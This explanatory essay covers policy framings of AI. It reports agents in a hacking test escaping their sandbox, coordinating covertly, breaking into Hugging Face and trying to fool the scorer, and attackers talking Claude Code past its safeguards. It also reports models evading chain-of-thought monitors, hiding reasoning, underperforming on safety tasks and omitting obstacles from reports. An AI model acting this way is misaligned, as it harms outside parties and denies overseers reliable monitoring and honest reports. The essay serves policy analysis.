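# Security threat, extinction risk or economic opportunity: how policymakers disagree about AI

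## What are policymakers disagreeing about?

Governments around the world are writing policy for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) without agreeing on what kind of problem it is. Some officials treat AI as a threat to national security. Others think it could end human life, and still others see it mainly as a source of economic growth that an overly cautious government might miss. This disagreement affects which policy tools they choose, such as subsidies, licences, audits, export controls, liability rules, bans and treaties. An official who worries about a rival state will choose different tools from one who worries about the technology itself.

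Most of the argument is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Increasingly, it is also about agents, models that can run commands, browse the web and work through long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, agents that the American company OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and officials have drawn very different lessons from the incident.

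### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The test, called ExploitGym, requires an agent to attack a piece of software through a specified vulnerability and bring back a string of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and disabled some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

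OpenAI described the sequence of events in a technical report that August. On 8 July agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory, the service that supplied their software packages, and reached the public internet through it. They also used Artifactory as a message board by writing notes in folder names. Two days later one agent found 14 login credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models and datasets, and posted them on the board. By 13 July agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, and the company connected it to Hugging Face a day later.

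Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that roughly 1,200 agents used the board, that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a way to generate the flag for any task. But the agents assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for a way to fool the check. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and the effort did not raise their scores.

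These figures are the best available, but they are rough. Wijk and colleagues had to use AI tools for much of the reading, and they describe those tools as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and they did not cover events after 13 July. The direct damage seems to have been small. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

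### Three readings of the same event

OpenAI's first public notice, on 21 July, was headed "Security" and described a security incident (OpenAI, 2026). Seen as a security breach, the incident was fairly ordinary. It involved a flawed package server, unsecured credentials and gaps in monitoring, and the remedies are the usual ones of patching, isolating and monitoring systems. It concerns the state because other people might do the same on purpose. OpenAI warned in August that attackers may start to use collectives of autonomous agents. That would be misuse, meaning harm done by people who use an AI system for a hostile or criminal purpose. Nobody misused an AI system in July, so on this reading the incident matters because it showed what attackers might do. The American government has partly treated the incident this way. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block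 of AI Governance*, reports that the White House asked an under secretary of war to design the process by which AI companies report incidents.

By late August OpenAI had broadened its account of the attack. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called it a "warning shot" and traced it to misalignment, the company's term for models pursuing something other than what their developer intended. Training had reinforced complex forms of cheating. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, which made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that they were attacking an outside company and that this was probably beyond the scope of their task, but they continued. If misalignment is the main problem, better security is only a temporary fix. One of the three investigators, writing in a personal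 capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, thought the attack might be the last such warning anyone gets.

This is the loss-of-control reading. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and that nobody can reliably stop or correct them. The events of July fit the first half of that definition better than the second. OpenAI's staff took Artifactory offline on 5 July, after an outage, and agents had a new message board running by 8 July. But the people leading the repair did not realise that the earlier message board existed, and OpenAI began shutting the test runs down once it understood what was happening. The agents got as far as they did partly through skill and partly because people were not paying attention. The events of July do not show whether people could stop a far more capable system so easily.

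California's government has a third account, which treats the attack as a product failure for which the developer should be held responsible. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta compared AI to a car or a toy, which nobody may build or test without proper safeguards.

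OpenAI's own timeline gives this reading considerable support. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged strange activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that there was no need to stop the run. California goes further and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is not a count of successful attacks, and no court has yet tested the allegations. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

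Policymakers' interpretations sometimes also affect how they describe the facts. A coalition of state attorneys general accused OpenAI of having "released" the model, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI describes the model chiefly responsible as a research prototype that it never intended to release. The word "released" suits a complaint about an unsafe product but poorly describes an experiment that got out.

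The readings are mostly compatible, though. OpenAI's technical report has one chapter of lessons for security and another of lessons for alignment. Senator Josh Hawley wrote of models "going rogue" and also called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" in a letter quoted in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026).

### Framing and securitisation

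Political scientists call this sort of selection framing. In the standard definition, from a 1993 article by Robert Entman, to frame an issue is to pick out some aspects of it and make them more prominent. A speaker can use a frame to define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. California's complaint contains all four. The problem is danger to the public, the cause is a company that put growth ahead of safety, the judgement is that OpenAI acted knowingly, and the remedy is an injunction with penalties. If the cause is instead a training method that rewards cheating, a court order looks like a much less direct fix, although the threat of one might still push companies to look for a better method. A frame need not be dishonest under Entman's definition, and anyone who describes a complicated event in a paragraph has to use one.

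A second theory deals with threats in particular. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that issues become security issues through a process they called securitisation. Someone with standing declares that a valued thing (the "referent object") faces a threat to its survival, and asks for measures that ordinary politics would not permit, such as secrecy or emergency powers. This is a "securitising move", and it succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it. The theory leaves open whether the threat is real, so it can help describe a debate but not settle it.

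By this standard, asking a defence official to organise incident reports is not securitisation, because the task is routine. A person who warns of human extinction and a person who warns of a foreign rival have different referent objects, humanity and the nation, but both are asking for exceptional measures. The theory therefore also explains how a warning about extinction can end up strengthening a programme aimed at a foreign rival.

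### The main framings

The framings below are simplifications, and few officials fit one exactly. Debates about the first three often leave out the fourth, the present-harm framing.

| | What is at stake | Who or what causes the danger | How soon | What government is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Security framing** | The nation's safety and its lead over rivals | Hostile states, criminals, or a rival that pulls ahead | Now for cyberattacks, over years for the balance of power | Defending the country, building its capabilities and denying them to enemies |
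| **Extinction framing** | Human survival, or humanity's control over its own future | AI systems that humans cannot control | Disputed, from a few years to decades, with no second chance | Slowing, restricting or halting dangerous development, preferably with other states |
| **Opportunity framing** | Growth, jobs and competitiveness | Slow adoption, and rules that cause it | Now, since every year of delay has a cost | Funding, building and clearing obstacles |
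| **Present-harm framing** | The rights and livelihoods of people whom AI already affects | Companies and agencies that deploy AI, and the inequalities they build on | Already here | Enforcing rights, stopping harmful uses and compensating victims |

The extinction framing mostly concerns superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In autumn 2026, however, the Trump administration began using "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, as MeriTalk (2026) reported. An American official who uses the phrase may therefore mean any kind of AI, including a customer-service chatbot.

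Each row of the table combines a claim about facts, a claim about values and a claim about what governments can do, so evidence for one row need not count against the others. An official who believes that superintelligence could kill everyone, but that no treaty would restrain China, may want her own country to build it first and so vote with colleagues who care only about China. A second official who shares her fears but has more faith in treaties will want a halt. Their disagreement is about what governments can do. Two others might accept all the same forecasts but, because their values differ, disagree about how much growth to give up for a small reduction in risk.

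California's government holds several of these positions at once. The state is suing OpenAI, but it also drew $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, which helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Its governor has backed a power to order the emergency shutdown of dangerous AI systems. He also signed laws that autumn to protect children, workers and people who live near data centres, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) described. These positions are compatible, because a government can want an industry's money while worrying about its worst accidents and objecting to how it treats people now.

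### Present harms, and what three framings leave out

Those protective laws belong to the present-harm framing, the view that AI matters chiefly for harms already occurring, such as bias, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. They fit poorly into the division between security, extinction and opportunity because those three framings concern aggregates: the nation for security, the species for extinction, and usually a single growth figure for opportunity. None of the three covers who gains and who loses within the total. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, an opinion piece about displaced workers, points to the White House's new task force as an example. Its remit to plan for threats is a fine start but does not obviously cover people who have lost their jobs.

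Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) make the most direct comparison of these outlooks in *The Stories We Govern By*, which examines one founding text from each of three camps. For existential risk, they chose *The Problem* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-standing organisation that warns of extinction from AI. For "accelerationism", the wish to speed technology up, they chose the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the investor Marc Andreessen. For the critical camp, they chose the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies harms to marginalised communities. They compared the future each text promotes or warns of, its view of the social order, the role it gives to science and technology, and how much power it says people have to change course.

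MIRI foresees superintelligent systems that wipe out humanity, and wants a global "off switch" for their development. Andreessen regards growth as the source of everything good, entrepreneurs as its producers, and regulators as obstacles. DAIR wants communities to help design technology and to be free to refuse it, so that not building something can be the right outcome. On the fourth dimension, Oldenburg and Papyshev find that the texts are unexpectedly similar, because each presents the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt its author's remedy. The two researchers argue that this determinism narrows the options policymakers consider.

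That finding is weaker than it looks, because one text cannot represent a whole camp, and the researchers themselves call their study a snapshot. They also chose manifestos, whose writers nearly always tell readers that disaster or glory depends on what they do next, so part of the similarity may come from the genre. Saying "this will happen unless we act" also isn't really determinism, since it implies that we can change the outcome. The researchers leave the question of how such ideas reach governments to later interviews. None of the three manifestos represents the security view, and national rivalry comes up only when the researchers turn to the policies of actual states, where it is prominent. This suggests that the public argument is a poor guide to what officials think.

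They recommend that governments drop the grand narratives and work from observed consequences. Governments would collect cases in which AI has done harm or good, publish them, try out rules on a small scale and revise them. They answer the objection that a catastrophe might be observable only once it is too late by saying that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable. The Hugging Face attack eventually proved to be both. But somebody has to decide which cases to collect, and that decision depends on how they frame AI. California already had a law that required AI companies to report serious safety incidents. State officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

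## What is the case for treating AI as a national security threat?

Officials who call AI a national security threat may be making either of two arguments. The first is that AI lets hostile states, criminals and terrorists do things they could not do before, or do what they already do faster and more cheaply. The second is that the country that leads in AI will gain an advantage its rivals cannot undo. Politicians often make both arguments in the same speech, but the two rest on different premises and usually lead to different policies.

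The attacker argument holds only if AI adds to what attackers can already do with a search engine and ordinary tools, attackers can get hold of capable systems, and defenders gain less from AI than attackers do. If so, a powerful model released without precautions is dangerous no matter who built it. That is a reason to test models before release, limit who can use their riskiest functions, and sometimes hold a model back. It can also be a reason to get a model to defenders quickly.

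The argument about rivals assumes that leadership in AI turns into military or political power, that a lead lasts long enough to be useful, and that the rival would use the power worse. It usually also assumes that safety rules slow the leader enough to matter. If these assumptions hold, delay is itself a danger, and the natural policies are subsidies, light regulation and export controls that slow only the other side. If a new American model were very good at breaking into networks, that would be a reason to delay its release under the first argument, but a reason to be glad the model is American under the second.

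### Cyberattacks

Much of the best public evidence for the attacker argument comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models. AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines, to test whether models can carry out a 32-step attack, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, became the first to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

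The test was easier than a real attack because the model began inside the network, nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI also tracks how quickly AI models are improving at hacking. It estimates how long a human expert would take to complete each of a set of self-contained hacking tasks, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains, and the next two leading models,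 Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, improved faster than even that trend. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten security professionals, separately estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months for the period since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

AISI's tests clearly show that models are improving, but the exact rate is uncertain. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tasks are now too short to measure the best models. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task, which keeps results comparable over the years but understates what a determined attacker could do with the model. Even an exact doubling time for these tasks wouldn't show how fast damage will grow,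 because damage also depends on who is attacking and how quickly victims repair their systems.

AISI responded to the missing defences by building a harder network, Zero Energy, which took five months. It has no planted route in, and its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that watches for malicious activity. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had taken control of the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

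A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human team was watching for intruders, and an important Windows protection was disabled for technical reasons. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a router mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises on defence against hacking, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also said that many real company networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

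A different test suggests that the models' abilities are still limited. Irregular, a security company, worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest category.

None of these tests shows whether defenders gain as much as attackers. Defenders can use the same models, and in a two-week exercise AISI staff used several to search a copy of their research platform and found a weakness that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. But finding a flaw helps an attacker immediately, whereas a defender still has to fix it. The NCSC now wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours. Haigh admits that little in its advice is new, but many organisations have not managed to follow the earlier version.

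### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

At least one group of attackers has used AI in this way outside simulations. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described a group it labelled GTG-1002 and attributed with high confidence to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. The operators told the model that it was doing legitimate testing for a security firm and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and people stepped in at four to six decision points in each campaign.

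The main caveat about AISI's tests is that the safeguards were off. In the GTG-1002 campaign they were on, and the attackers talked their way past them. But Anthropic was able to notice the activity and ban the accounts because the model was running on Anthropic's own service. It could not have done that if the attackers had been running a downloaded model on their own machines.

The incident is still weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Nearly everything known about it comes from Anthropic, which did not publish the technical traces that would let outsiders check its account. The group mostly used standard tools. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to verify its work. The operators apparently had a state's backing, so we can't infer much from their success about what amateurs could do.

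AI-assisted attacks have since hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). But "AI-assisted" can mean anything from a translated phishing email to an operation like GTG-1002, so the list of victims doesn't show how much AI contributed to the attacks.

### Biological weapons

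Biology dominates discussions of the worst kinds of AI misuse because nobody can recall a virus once it is released, while victims of a hack can usually rebuild their systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the US Senate in July 2023 that within two to three years AI could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a biological attack.

In 2024 AISI first tested a model that outscored people with biology PhDs on a private set of questions about general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques. Later models have scored far higher. But laboratory work also depends on practical skill, which written tests barely measure.

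In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with practical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with the help of either AI models or the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. That is about four people compared with five, a difference that chance could easily have produced.

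AI may still give novices some help. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and from the pooled data the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest hindrance and a large benefit. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have detected only a very large effect on the main measure. It also tested only novices, and a trained biologist with bad intentions might gain more or less from the same help. The models dated from mid-2025, and the cyber results suggest that AI has improved considerably since then.

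For biological attacks, the argument that AI could help attackers therefore rests more on the size of the possible harm than on measured effects. I don't think that makes it a bad argument, because governments routinely prepare for unlikely disasters. Some of the precautions, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, also cost little and would help against attackers who don't use AI.

### How far ahead is the United States?

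Concern about rival countries is mostly about China. The United States leads China by a wide margin in private AI investment but only narrowly in model performance. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* puts private investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States, 23 times China's $12.4 billion, although the Chinese figure leaves out much of what the state spends. The same report found that the best American model was 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, and that the two countries had swapped first place several times since early 2025.

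The gap used to be wider. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the previous year's index, in which the American lead on Chatbot Arena fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Chatbot Arena rates models by having users vote between two anonymous answers. The percentages are hard to interpret because the rating scale's zero point is arbitrary and because users are judging which answer they prefer, not a model's military value.

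AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the best models that anyone can download with the best closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. The two downloadable models tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are both Chinese. They performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The comparison covers only cyber skills, and AISI cautions that future downloadable models may not match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

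These months matter to people worried about attackers because they are the time defenders have before anyone can get similar capabilities without safeguards. They are also roughly the size of the lead over China, so they matter to people worried about that country too.

### What would winning consist of?

People who talk about winning the AI race seldom say what winning would mean. It could mean a temporary military or intelligence advantage, such as finding flaws in a rival's networks before the rival does. A lead of a few months could matter a lot in a crisis, but the country would have to keep renewing it. Winning could also mean a commercial advantage. If the world builds its software and data centres around American products, switching becomes expensive, so the advantage can outlast a lead in quality. That is a good reason to want exports, but losing the advantage would not threaten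 a nation's survival.

The third possibility is that AI systems become good enough to do AI research themselves, so that a small lead grows into an overwhelming one. This is the only scenario in which a lead of a few months could be decisive. It is also the one in which the winner is most likely to lose control of its systems, because they would be improving faster than people could check them. The most dramatic case for racing therefore depends on much the same forecast as the case for fearing extinction.

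### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept that forecast in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but argue against an open race. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. If one state builds superintelligence and controls it, that state could dominate every other. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. Its rivals lose either way.
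2. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds.
3. They also have the means. They could begin with spying and covert interference in training, move on to cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, and in the end bomb the data centres.
4. Each state knows this, expects that a bid for dominance would fail, and so does not make one.

They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think the leading AI powers are already in this position. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke which response, building data centres away from cities, and allowing some inspection. The rest of their strategy is more conventional. States would keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and compete in areas such as chip manufacturing and drones,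 while ordinary AI development continued.

One objection is that a rival might not be able to see the work it is supposed to deter. Abiri notes that this work happens inside commercial data centres, where monitoring is hard, and that a single stolen copy of a model can restart it elsewhere. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that states don't need a perfect view, because the largest data centres are hard to hide and AI companies are easy to spy on. Their reply is reasonable for the buildings but less so for what happens inside them, since OpenAI itself took about a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

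Critics also ask where the red line would be, given that capabilities grow gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that nuclear deterrence worked with vague lines too, and that a project to fully automate AI research would be recognisable enough. A harder question is whether anyone would carry out the threat. Sabotage might only delay a project, and bombing a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia could start a war between nuclear powers. Defenders answer that attackers can repeat and escalate sabotage, and that a state facing permanent subjection would accept the risk.

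Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of the research organisation RAND question the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates against an attack that has already happened, whereas under MAIM it must strike first, on uncertain intelligence, against something that may never work. Each side therefore has a reason to act early and on rumours. Hendrycks and his co-authors can fairly say that this danger exists whether or not anyone endorses their doctrine, since a frightened state might attack a rival's data centres anyway. But that supports MAIM as a description of the situation much more than as a policy to rely on. The proposal looks most useful as a way to press states to negotiate, because those that fear sabotage have a reason to let others check what they are doing.

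### Does racing make a country safer?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes the rival argument's policy conclusion that a country should put off safety rules until it has won the AI race. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow development substantially, and arriving first brings more security than the lack of safeguards takes away. He thinks all three premises are false.

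His case against a lasting lead is fairly strong, at least for current systems. Besides the narrowing scores, he points to published models, researchers who change employers, and falling costs. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. His case is weaker against the possibility that AI research will start to accelerate itself, because there he relies mainly on comparisons with nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and biotechnology, none of which can improve its own design.

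The claim that good rules barely slow anyone down is the weakest part. Much of the evidence comes from other industries. Abiri reports, for example, that financial firms in a British scheme for supervised trials attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but firms that complete such a scheme may have been more promising to begin with. To show that China also regulates AI, he mentions that a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. This example counts against the claim, because the delay was as long as the gap AISI measured between the best closed models and the best downloadable ones.

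On the third premise, he argues that racing exposes a country to the dangers it is trying to avoid. In the near term, removing rules on labelling and liability makes it easier for foreign states to spread disinformation. Within a few years, the absence of model testing and DNA screening helps people who want biological weapons. Further ahead, countries in a hurry may deploy systems they cannot control.

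Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, see another danger in the United States' own military use of AI. They argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that talk of an arms race has led the country to accept AI in military systems at lower standards of reliability than engineers established for nuclear technology during the Cold War. An enemy could exploit the resulting flaws. Adopting AI quickly therefore does not guarantee that a country is well defended, although the paper explains how standards could slip more than it measures how far they have slipped.

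The best reply to Abiri is that restraint by one country may give the lead to a less careful one. If the United States had a six-month lead and used all of it for testing, Chinese developers could catch up, and American caution would no longer apply to the most capable systems. Amodei made a version of this argument to the Senate in 2023. Abiri cites the rapid spread of AI as a reason not to race, but it also limits what domestic rules can achieve, because an attacker who cannot get help from an American model may be able to download a Chinese one.

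Abiri answers that a country can lead in AI and still be unsafe, because rivals can copy or steal its best model and remove the safeguards. A country that races may just be supplying its rivals. His example is poor, since he says the weights of Meta's Llama 3 leaked, but Meta published them. His argument still holds, though, and it suggests that a country worried about China should start by protecting its models from theft. He also disputes the idea that China has no rules for AI. Developers there have had to submit models for security assessment since 2023, but those rules deal heavily with political content, so they don't show that Chinese developers take more care over cyberattacks or loss of control.

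The reply is strongest against burdensome rules that only one country adopts. It is weak against measures that take almost no time, such as incident reporting or better protection of model weights, and it doesn't apply to limits that both countries accept and can verify, which the new US-China dialogue could in principle explore. A careful country's lead also makes the world safer only if the country uses some of it for precautions, such as testing a model for two months before deploying it. Which country is ahead matters much less if officials treat every month of delay as a defeat.

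## What is the case for treating AI as an extinction-level risk?

The extinction argument is about what AI systems might do on their own. It needs no hostile state or terrorist, and it applies whether the developer is in California or Beijing. It has four premises:

1. People will build AI systems more capable than humans.
2. The goals of those systems may not match ours.
3. Systems with different goals would have reason to resist correction.
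4. Humans could then fail to regain control.

If all four are true, what happens to people depends on the systems' goals, and in the worst case everyone dies.

The argument predates current AI technology. In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), Muehlhauser and Salamon examined the claims that human-level AI had a substantial chance of arriving before 2100 and that vastly superhuman AI might soon follow. They also examined the claim that such AI could destroy everything people value if nobody controlled it, but would benefit humanity enormously if controlled.

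MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Others claim only that the risk is too high to ignore. This weaker claim is much easier to defend and is enough to concern a government.

Some direct evidence supports the first two premises, but the third and fourth rest mainly on reasoning because nobody has built a system capable enough to test them.

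### Will AI surpass humans?

AI already outperforms people at some tasks, and it overtook them very quickly at a few. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that became better than any human at the board game Go in three days, without seeing any human games. MIRI also points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that adding chips is easier than enlarging a brain. MIRI therefore sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level.

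Go is a favourable example because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, which much other work lacks. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that recent progress in mathematics and coding relied on fast, checkable feedback, while fields such as biology may need slower and more expensive tests in the real world. So AI could be superhuman in a few fields long before it is superhuman in general.

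Critics often call the extinction risk speculative, and the case for it does rest partly on a forecast of when AI will surpass humans. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, thinks superintelligence is probably still distant, according to Slovenske novice's *Strokovnjak za umetno inteligenco*. Geoffrey Hinton, who pioneered the methods behind current AI, told Fortune (2026) that AI might match Einstein within 20 years, though perhaps not in the next few. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away.

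The disagreement is mostly about timing, and a government has reason to prepare for a danger 20 years away if the preparations take that long. Several years without progress in AI would be evidence against the forecast.

### Would its goals match ours?

Developers train a model by rewarding certain behaviour, not by writing goals into its code, and the model may learn something other than what they meant to reward. For example, OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to training that had reinforced cheating.

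AISI has since tested whether models stay within the limits of a hacking task. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra went beyond its assignment and completed an attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. In its reasoning, Astra often acknowledged the limits but carried on anyway. The behaviour became much less common when the researchers said explicitly that anything not listed was off limits.

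These results show that models do things their developers don't want, but not that any model has a lasting goal of its own. Clearer instructions would do little to stop a model that had one. More encouragingly, Astra triggered about half as many warnings of serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, so a more capable model doesn't always behave worse. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, cautioned reporters that progress in intelligence "does not guarantee progress in alignment" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

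### Can developers still check what models are doing?

How far anyone can trust the encouraging results depends on whether a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it and whether researchers can see why it acts as it does.

Current models work through a problem in writing before they act. People and monitoring software can check this record, called the chain of thought, for signs of trouble. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that their work would have been much harder without the chain of thought, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

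OpenAI reported in September that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. One reason is that Astra can control what it writes there. OpenAI instructed models to alter their reasoning in various ways across more than 13,000 tasks. On reasoning of medium length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. Financial Express reports that Astra also wrote much less in some cases when it had information that it was being monitored. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

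The 60.9% figure measures what Astra could do when instructed, and OpenAI says the results do not mean that the model routinely deceives users. Astra could not yet hide its methods consistently on complicated problems. But a monitor that works only when the model does not disguise its reasoning is a weak safeguard against the kind of system the extinction argument is about.

Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in the earlier GPT-6 Astra, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests, but GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests and more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports.

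Test awareness is not itself evidence of misbehaviour, since artificial tests often look artificial, but it makes a good score harder to interpret because the model may be behaving well only for the test. Monitoring results are hard to interpret too, because a fall in warnings could mean that a model misbehaves less or that its misbehaviour has become harder to see. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* describes OpenAI's finding that Astra did worse work on tasks presented as safety research and that OpenAI's monitors had not flagged this. OpenAI has no evidence that the model was acting strategically. It is now looking into methods that examine a model's internal activity directly.

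### Would AI resist correction, and could people switch it off?

An AI system could achieve almost any goal more easily with more money, computing power and influence, and less easily if it were switched off. A system that plans well would therefore tend to protect itself and gather resources, whatever its goal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) sets out this reasoning and rejects the common idea that only a conscious system could be a threat. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that a capable system might fake good behaviour in training so that it could gain power later, which is why researchers worry about AI systems that can tell when they are being tested.

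The reasoning is good, but a system that has a reason to resist correction may not do so. The argument applies best to a system that pursues a distant goal single-mindedly, and most current models do a task and stop. Developers might also train systems to accept correction even when it interferes with their work.

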